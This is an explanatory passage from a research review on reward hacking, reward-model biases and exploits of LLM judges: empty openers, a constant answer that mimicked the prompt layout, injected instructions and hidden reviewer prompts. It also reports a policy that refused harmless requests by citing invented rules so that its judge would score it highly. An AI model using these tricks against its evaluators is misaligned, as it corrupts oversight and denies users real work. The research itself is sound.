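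Noise alone can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then real, so the gold score keeps rising too. The authors thought quality fell mainly because strong selection favours answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

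These curves have the shape that Christiano's argument predicts, with approval still rising after quality has begun to fall. But no person acted as an overseer. The proxy's errors were failures to match another reward model, and the authors noted that their results leave out any mismatch between raters' labels and what people really want. The results also leave out deliberate manipulation, which the authors believed their models were too weak to attempt. They warned that the laws might break down for stronger models. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. That would fit the view that the optimisation method found the errors, rather than the policy's own cleverness, though two sizes are little evidence.

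Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning law also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may not matter much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that under certain conditions, true quality has at most one peak or trough as selection increases, so quality that has risen and then started to fall won't recover with more selection.

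The square root in d remained unexplained in the 2022 paper, as did the precise effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, account for both by treating optimisation as a choice among many answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. Even with a perfect judge, the expected quality of the best of n such answers grows only like the square root of log n. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly like log n, so quality first rises like the square root of the KL divergence, which is d. An imperfect judge is also limited by its data. If K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of preference comparisons and σ is the spread of true quality, then the possible gain is at most

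σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit, and the proxy's errors can do more harm.

In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than a curve rising in proportion to M. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. More data of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise against. These experiments again used a reward model in place of people, and they selected among a policy's answers without training the policy.

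### Biases that remain in reward models

The laws give the size of the loss but don't identify the errors that cause it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some well-known errors persist in five reward models, including the one that led a major benchmark at the time.

A test for length bias took a school mathematics problem and compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, one concise and the other nearly three times as long. An older reward model was much better at choosing the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models had the reverse bias and more often chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

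All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Adding an expression of uncertainty before the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models gave the higher score to the one that expressed no uncertainty. Training a policy on such scores could teach it to sound certain whether or not its answers are correct.

To measure bias towards agreeing with the user, the researchers took questions that a reward model had got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time, depending on the model. This bias was also the hardest to remove. The researchers could reduce the biases about length, uncertainty and position by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to each, and cancelling it. The same method couldn't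 reduce agreement with wrong users without losing some agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and found signs that it favoured needless elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses reward models' bias towards length, extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type. Methods meant to make reward models robust don't always help. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compared similar answers with and without a certain keyword, and three reward models built for robustness all favoured answers with the keyword, the worst of them 96.8% of the time.

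These biases resemble what Christiano called a broken intuition, a snap reaction that is usually right but sometimes badly wrong. A reward model also produces its score in one step and gives no reasons. Christiano suggested asking again with the details varied, and these researchers did something close to that when they changed only the length or confidence of an answer. The bias towards agreeing with the user is the closest to a broken intuition. Users are often right, so agreement is often a good sign, which makes it hard to pick out the cases where it misleads.

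Christiano imagined rare failures that an adversary would have to look for, but these biases show up in ordinary answers, so optimisation only has to push further in a direction that already raises the reward. It is also unclear how many of the biases come from people. Raters may well like confident answers that agree with them, but the newer models' penalty on long answers looks more like a side effect of how developers chose the data. To study biases that don't come from people, *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 pairs in which people had rejected the longer answer, even though it had at least as much formatting as the other. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher in these pairs contradicts people's choices, so the error comes from the model.

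### Which training schemes are most exposed

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several approaches by a system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper (the model that trains or checks it). The ratings are subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, including RLHF | Medium | High | High |
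| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge | Medium | High | High |
| Learning to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification with imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that look for faults | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The top two approaches are rated highly because of incentive, since the helper supplies the training signal. "Incentive" need not imply that the system wants anything. The authors note that the adversary might be a fairly stupid optimisation process such as gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters. People can correct the reward model during training, but the policy may find new errors faster than people can fix them, or it may learn to fool the people as well.

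A system that learns to imitate has little incentive to fool anyone, because its task is to match a fixed set of examples. Its closest equivalent to reward hacking is copying those examples too closely, which is relatively harmless. But imitation gets a system only to about human level. In iterated amplification, which is meant to go further, a model asks questions of copies of itself. It has a strong incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail, but it is also well placed to find such questions. If one copy gives a corrupted answer, the error can spread to every answer that depends on it.

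Auditing tools stay relatively safe as long as developers don't train on their results, but some optimisation pressure still reaches them. If developers respond to alarms by changing the settings and starting again, they are unintentionally searching for a model that passes. They will eventually keep one, and it may have passed only because the tool missed the fault.

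## Meaningless inputs that AI judges accept

If a judge always accepts a particular worthless answer, training against that judge can lead a policy to write almost nothing else. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped answering questions because its judge accepted the opening words of a solution with nothing after them.

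### A policy that stopped answering

The researchers were training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acted as the judge. It was given each question, the smaller model's response and a reference answer, and it output YES if the response agreed with the reference and NO if it didn't. A YES earned a reward of 1 and a NO earned 0. During the run, the responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the output probabilities had shifted, rose sharply.

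The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases it wrote only "Thought Process:". Most of the other responses were promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge passed about 90% of these empty responses.

Nobody had been looking for such an input. Training probably found it because solutions often begin with words like these, so the policy only had to stop early. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment with another judge, in which 5 of 10 training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which took hold within about 170 steps. The other five runs did not collapse, so a judge with this flaw doesn't always ruin the policy.

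### Ten inputs against ten judges

Zhao and colleagues next tested the weakness by submitting each of ten responses as the entire answer to more than 18,000 questions. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers, including the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five sets. Two cover many subjects, and the other three cover mathematics: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (high school) and AIME (olympiad level).

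The table shows how often ten existing judges answered YES to the ten responses. None of the responses answers anything, so every YES is a false positive. The judges were given the right answer, and the general-purpose models were instructed to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

| Judge | Average over all inputs and question sets | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
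| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Developers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers. The others are general-purpose models, all old by the standards of late 2026, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

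Acceptance rates varied widely by question set and by input, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty responses on one of the general question sets and 28.2% on AIME. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on grade-school problems but 3.6% on AIME. On AIME, General-Verifier rejected most of the inputs almost every time but accepted one opener on 87% of the problems. A developer who tested any of these judges on only one question set, or with only a handful of inputs, could easily have thought it safe.

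The punctuation marks are the closest real counterpart to Christiano's magic phrase, which makes an agent fail regardless of what the words mean. Meaning doesn't fully explain why judges accept the openers either, since GPT-4o accepted the word for "solution" on grade-school problems 40.1% of the time in English, 25.0% in Chinese, 1.9% in Spanish and 0.5% in Japanese. But Christiano was thinking of a phrase that an adversary might have to search for, and these inputs are some of the most common strings in written text. The judges also seem unlikely to have learned this weakness from people, since no human marker would accept a colon as the solution to an equation.

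### Do large judges solve the problem themselves?

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were not consistently safer judges. The smallest model made the fewest false positives, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

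The paper offers a tentative explanation. The smallest model compares the texts literally and rejects any response that looks different. Slightly larger models detect rough similarities and accept too many answers, while medium-sized models can compare answers properly. The largest models solve the problem themselves and output YES when their own solution matches the reference answer, without properly considering the response they were supposed to judge. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this.

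They tested the idea by removing the question, so that the judge received only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. These results strongly support the idea and suggest an easy fix for mathematics. But on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge can't solve a question it wasn't given, so something else must cause most of the errors there.

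The explanation also fits poorly with the results on the hardest problems. Llama 3 70B accepted a blank space as the answer to 95.1% of the AIME problems. It had to reply with a single word, and it is very unlikely that it could have solved nearly all of these problems without writing out any working. Llama 3 8B did almost as badly, so the rise and fall with model size may be peculiar to the Qwen models.

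Letting a judge reason before its verdict gave mixed results. Some judges reasoned step by step in five separate runs, and the majority verdict counted. Qwen2.5 72B then accepted 95.5% of the empty responses on grade-school problems, 81.0% on MATH and 38.1% on AIME, as one would expect if it accepted them on problems it could solve itself. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate on grade-school problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The vote gave little protection because all five verdicts came from the same judge.

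### The repaired judge

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to resist these inputs. They started from an existing collection of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it NO. That sentence is typically just a statement that solving the problem requires finding certain quantities. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

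The smaller repaired judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted the ten empty inputs 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. The 32-billion-parameter version accepted them 0.8% of the time on average and 5.4% at worst. The smaller judge's verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with those of human markers as well as GPT-4o's did, so it had not simply learned to say NO. None of the ten inputs appeared in the added examples, so the judge had not memorised them.

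Most of this improvement probably came from ordinary training as a judge rather than from the repair. Multi-sub RM, at the bottom of the table, is the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original 160,000 examples without the 20,000 new ones. It already averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model before any training as a judge. The new examples helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where they cut the average rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

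The verdicts in the original examples came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same judge that had rewarded the collapsed policy. The model trained on these verdicts was still much less prone to the weakness, probably because the responses Qwen labelled were real attempts at an answer, and its verdicts on those were mostly correct.

A list of banned phrases would not have been enough. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their openers and tried six of them. GPT-4o accepted these on 5% to 26% of questions on average, depending on the question set. The repaired judge is still vulnerable too. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tried a large pool of automatically discovered inputs and found that it accepted at least one of them on 2% to 10% of questions. A related judge without the repair did so on 2% to 11%.

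The repair worked well on its own family of examples but made almost no difference on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi find the same limitation across the field, where researchers have tested most repairs for faulty checkers against only one kind of error.

### The constant answer that won on benchmarks

A year earlier, a different worthless response had beaten the best models on public leaderboards. Many benchmarks use an LLM judge to score a model's answers or compare them with a reference model's, and a high rank is good publicity for a new model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same text whatever the question. GPT-4 was the judge on all three benchmarks they tried.

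| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Constant answers containing self-praise or an instruction to choose them won less than 1% of the time. The successful text imitated the layout of the form in which the judge receives the answers, which obscured where the answer ended and the judge's instructions resumed. This alone achieved a 76.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and an automatic search for a better beginning raised it to 86.5%. The researchers ran that search on questions from another source, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have prevented the attack.

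The imitation layout alone rarely fooled two Llama 3 judges, winning 2.9% and 0.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that these models follow instructions less well than GPT-4 and so were harder to mislead with false ones. Adding the automatic search raised the win rates to about 95%. The researchers designed this attack deliberately, whereas the collapsed policy found its empty openers by accident.

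The obvious countermeasures failed. AlpacaEval already adjusted its win rates to keep long answers from having an unfair advantage, but this helped the constant answer, which was short. The researchers also considered a benchmark that keeps its real form secret and publishes only reworded versions. They searched using the reworded versions and still got a 92.1% win rate with a Llama 3 judge that used the real form. A filter for improbable text, set to accept normal answers, missed the version that had a 76.8% win rate.

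The Arena-Hard-Auto team released a second version in 2025 with new questions and newer judges. New questions don't stop an answer that ignores the question, so any added protection would have to come from the newer judges. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends using a mechanical checker wherever one exists. When only an LLM can judge the answers, it advises evaluators to attack the judge themselves, report how much the scores change, and publish the exact prompt.

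### The judge's instructions matter as much as the judge

There are also other ways to attack LLM judges. Eight of the 45 studies surveyed by Al Masoud and colleagues cover attacks on these judges, either during training or once the judge is in use.

| What the attacker changes | What the judge gets wrong | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the judge's training data | Overrates the attacker's model | Score roughly triples |
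| Wording of the grading criteria | Prefers worse answers on a chosen topic | Accuracy on harmlessness falls by up to 27.9% |
| A few words added to a text | Overrates the text | Works up to about 70% of the time |
| Instructions to the judge | Obeys them instead of judging | 50–68% on open models, 27–44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus |
| Emoji placed inside harmful text | Rates it as safe | Detection falls by 12% on average |

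The attack on the grading criteria is perhaps the hardest to notice, because the judge continued to do well on standard tests and independent evaluators rated the altered criteria as better written than the originals. Attacks that add a few words fool judges that score one text at a time more easily than judges that compare two.

The broadest of the eight studies, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), tried 15 attacks and found that changing only the prompt template, the fixed text that states the judge's task and presents the answer, can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular template, and a developer who rewrites the template needs to measure the rate again. Zhao and colleagues used one template for all the general-purpose models but used each specialised judge's own template, so some of the specialised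 judges' advantage may come from better instructions.

The same study found attacks much more effective on tasks such as translation than on mathematics, whereas several of the judges Zhao and colleagues tested did worst on mathematics. The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. Misleading language has more ways to influence a judge that is assessing language, while an empty response seems to succeed most often when the judge can supply the missing answer itself.

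Commercial systems have similar weaknesses. In the study, researchers got past the defences of a judging service on Alibaba's cloud platform by combining manipulated content with a long stretch of irrelevant text, which raised average sub-scores from about 1.5 to over 6. They reported the problem to Alibaba.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Some scientists have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their own papers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 computer science preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white or tiny type that a human reader would miss, told any AI system to review the paper favourably. One author admitted that this was inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn. Another defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI.

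The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, responded that hiding an instruction in a paper to get a good review is scientific misconduct. It had forbidden reviewers to write reviews with language models, but said this did not excuse the authors, just as offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer is not supposed to take it. It allowed hidden text meant only to reveal that a reviewer used AI.

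Nikkei found attempts to influence reviews, but did not establish that any paper got a better review. The survey's figures for inserted instructions suggest that some would have worked on the models of the time if a reviewer had pasted in the whole paper. Unlike a stray colon, the inserted text has a clear meaning, and the judge may mistake it for part of its own instructions.

### Judges of text that an attack has distorted

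A judge can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it. Researchers who test whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful help usually have an LLM judge decide which attempts succeeded. These attacks often leave the model's output garbled or oddly phrased, and the judge may never have seen anything like it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four widely used safety judges against more than 6,400 human labels. The outputs came from four models under five kinds of attack, the simplest of which just repeated a harmful request. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to plain requests and 58% on another's. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the judges' scores hardly separated harmful from harmless outputs.

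These figures understate overall accuracy in an ordinary safety test because, to save effort, the researchers had people label only outputs that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the flagged outputs are the ones that count as successful attacks, and many of them were harmless.

Judges' errors distort comparisons between attacks. One attack, a form of best-of-n sampling, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and uses a judge to pick the most harmful output. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but after correction for the judge's mistakes it was the least successful. It had been finding the judge's weaknesses more than the model's, though its designers did not intend this.

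Asking several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. When the other three were all wrong about an output, one judge's accuracy dropped from 54% to 17%. Keeping only the 41 requests the judges handled best raised their average accuracy only to 70%.

A more varied panel can resist some attacks better. In one study covered by Al Masoud and colleagues' survey, committees of seven differently built models cut the success rate of inserted instructions to between 10% and 19%. But leading models tend to make the same mistakes, and according to Gupta and Joshi, nine of them together were worth only about two independent votes.

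## Weak models that fool stronger judges

Christiano's main hope was that an overseer could be smarter than the system trying to fool it, and could see some of that system's reasoning. The judge that accepted bare openers was ten times the size of the policy it was training, but it replied with a single word, so a fairer test of this hope would use a strong judge that reasons before it decides.

### A large judge and its smaller imitators

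Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. As in the work on overoptimisation laws, they treated one model's judgments as the truth. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before scoring an output from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to score outputs the same way, using about 164,000 examples scored by the gold judge.

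There were two kinds of small judge. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's, which mostly stopped them from producing badly formatted replies.

The small judges then supplied the rewards for three policies with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps on everyday requests, most of which have no answer that a script could check. The researchers kept the gold judge out of this training and used it only to score the policies on 1,000 new requests. They gave it the policies' outputs but no access to their inner workings, so the experiment tests only the first part of Christiano's hope.

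Policies trained on non-reasoning judges showed ordinary reward hacking. Most reached the top score from their own judge, while their gold scores peaked and then ended far lower. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the researchers tried at four strengths, didn't prevent it either.

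Based on gold scores alone, policies trained on the reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly and stayed high.

### What the gold judge rewarded

The researchers then read over 100 outputs from one of the successful policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused a harmless request by citing a rule it had made up, marked its answer as finished, and added a note praising the refusal. In the example they published in full, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real in its reasoning and gave the response 9 out of 9.

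A likely explanation is that developers train models like gpt-oss-120b to refuse forbidden requests, so a refusal that cites a rule resembles good behaviour. A person who had asked for a short essay would be unlikely to fall for it, so the weakness probably comes from how developers train language models rather than from human judgment.

More strangely, the policy learned to fool the gold judge, which had never given it a reward. Its rewards came from a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, half as many as the policy. That judge had learned to reason like the gold judge and may have picked up the same weakness. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores without showing them its reasoning. Policies trained with those judges showed ordinary reward hacking, which suggests that the policies had found errors the gold judge didn't share. These results fit Christiano's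 argument that a good imitator of a person inherits that person's weaknesses, although here the judge imitated a model.

The sudden rise in the policy's scores looks like the result of a chance discovery that training reinforced. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the policy planned any of this.

### Why agreement on a test set was a poor guide

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how well each small judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

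| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge | What its policies learned |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Ordinary reward hacking |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Ordinary reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Ordinary reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Outputs that fool the gold judge too |
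| Reasoning, 8 billion, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Outputs that fool the gold judge too |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to ordinary reward hacking. The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement but led to opposite results when the gold judge scored their policies. The test examples came from models not optimised against these judges, so they contained few, if any, of the outputs that the policies later learned to produce.

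Gupta and Joshi describe the opposite mismatch, in which a judge that works through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

The apparent successes may be more dangerous than ordinary reward hacking, where developers can watch the gold score and stop when it starts to fall. When the policy's outputs also fool the gold judge, the score keeps rising and developers see no reason to stop. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem only by reading the outputs.

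### The same trick on a judge the policy had never met

The researchers next tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, the newer version of a benchmark that the constant answer had topped. The test differed considerably from the training, because GPT-4.1 was the judge, it compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them singly, and the requests came from another source. On 250 creative writing requests, the policy won 89.6% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model. It ranked ahead of Gemini 2.5, at 85.2%, and just behind OpenAI's o3, at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on 500 harder requests, many of them about programming and mathematics.

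A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. It had learned to add invented user requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's real wishes and so favour the policy's answer over its rival's. Without the benchmark's correction for differences in style, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

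None of the small judges had learned from GPT-4.1, so copied reasoning can't explain this transfer. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and the two may share weaknesses that other companies' models lack. The result also depended on the starting model, since the two policies trained from Qwen models didn't reach the same level on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind the best models of late 2026, so its record is weak evidence about current judges.

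Warning the gold judge did not help. In preliminary runs, policies had already produced outputs designed to win high scores, so the researchers put clear markers around the output in the judge's prompt and instructed the judge to look for such content and rate any output containing it very poorly. After discovering the trick, they rewrote the prompt to target it and put rules in the system message, which carries the developer's instructions. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b to handle inserted instructions. The judge still missed the pattern, and in the published example it even wrote that the output contained nothing adversarial. The small judges had learned from scores the gold judge gave under this kind of warning, so training probably favoured whatever the warning failed to catch.

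### How much a stronger judge helps

The same gpt-oss-120b did much better in another experiment. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of specific criteria such as facts the answer should mention. The judge was gpt-oss-120b in some runs and GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper and weaker model, in others. Three of the strongest models of early 2026 checked the results, and the researchers counted the judge's credit for a criterion as wrong only if all three rejected it.

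With the weak judge, 39% of the newly credited medical criteria were wrong at the start of training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. On science questions, the rate rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

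The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger judge, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The paper therefore suggests that there may be a basic limit on how well models apply rubrics.

None of these errors resembles the invented rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b in Liu and colleagues' work. The judging format may explain the difference. A claim that the whole request is forbidden is less relevant to a judge deciding whether an answer mentions a particular drug than to a judge giving one overall score. The comparison is loose, though, because the policies, tasks and training also differed, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

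The strong judge also couldn't make up for a poor rubric. One policy was trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The three checking models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they compared the same answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to what an answer should contain, and less than 9% to whether its claims were true or what it should leave out. Applying this rubric more accurately doesn't remove the incentive to pad an answer.

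Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether a judge's safety depends on its own ability or on its lead over the policy. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy.

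The table shows the share of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted. Every judge started with a threshold at which it accepted about 80% of right answers.

| Judge | Size (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 16% | 47% |
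| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 | 1 | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo-2 | 7 | 27% | 89% |

The larger judge in each family was safer, but size was a poor guide across families, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did no better than a Qwen judge less than half its size. Three judges that accepted 27% or 28% of wrong answers before training later accepted between 76% and 89%, another sign that a test before training can mislead. Even the best judge, about 15 times the size of the policy, ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers.

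Most of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with an error, such as a correct method followed by a wrong final sum. None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points on average, and the accuracy of the policy trained with the smallest OLMo judge fell from 33% to 2%. When the larger policy was rewarded for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with correct rewards.

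A judge's lead over its policy mattered less than one might expect. A 3-billion-parameter judge paired with the smaller policy had a bigger lead, in both relative size and measured skill, than a 7-billion-parameter judge paired with the larger policy. Yet the smaller judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it had once rejected after only 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations properly. The paper also cites work on creative writing in which the size of the reward model mattered most, even when it was far larger than the policy, and work in which more accurate mathematical checkers were still vulnerable to reward hacking.

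The 2026 evidence favours using the strongest judge available, because doing so usually reduced the number of errors and delayed them in these experiments. It does not support the idea that a judge becomes safe once it is clearly more capable than the policy.

### The Go program that practised only against itself

The judges may have lacked relevant training rather than ability. General-purpose models such as GPT-4.1 are good at many things, but nobody had trained them to judge against an opponent that kept searching for their mistakes. A judge that was strong at this particular task might not be fooled.

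Go offers a way to test whether weak models can fool stronger judges. The game has strict rules and a clear winner, and the best programs learn it by playing millions of games against an opponent trying to beat them. KataGo, a Go program, picks its moves by evaluating positions, and a position it wrongly rates as safe is much like a judge's false positive.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The programs could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position but had no access to its weights. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead.

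The researchers blocked that trick and repeated the attack. This produced the attacker already mentioned, which won 97% of its games. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any human.

Neither attacker was good at Go, and both lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. A weak player can therefore reliably beat a much stronger one if it has found a weakness it can exploit. KataGo had practised only against itself, an opponent with the same blind spot.

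### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the program's training in December 2022, and the original attacker stopped winning. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

- **Training on known attack positions.** A retrained attacker used a slight variation on the ring and raised its win rate from zero to 92%, with 8% of the computation used for the defence. Another attacker found an unrelated trick in which KataGo kept giving away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games. The developer added examples of newer attacks, but the KataGo network of May 2024 still lost 56% of games to yet another ring, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
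- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against that version. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but a newcomer trained with less than 5% of its computation won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, the newcomer won only 4%. The last attacker in the series did better against deep search and won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.
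- **A different kind of network.** Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The researchers trained a program on a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of the best humans, but lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both designs in one network. In positions from 24 existing attack games, this reduced the chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. They didn't train a new attacker against the network, though new attackers had defeated the other defences.

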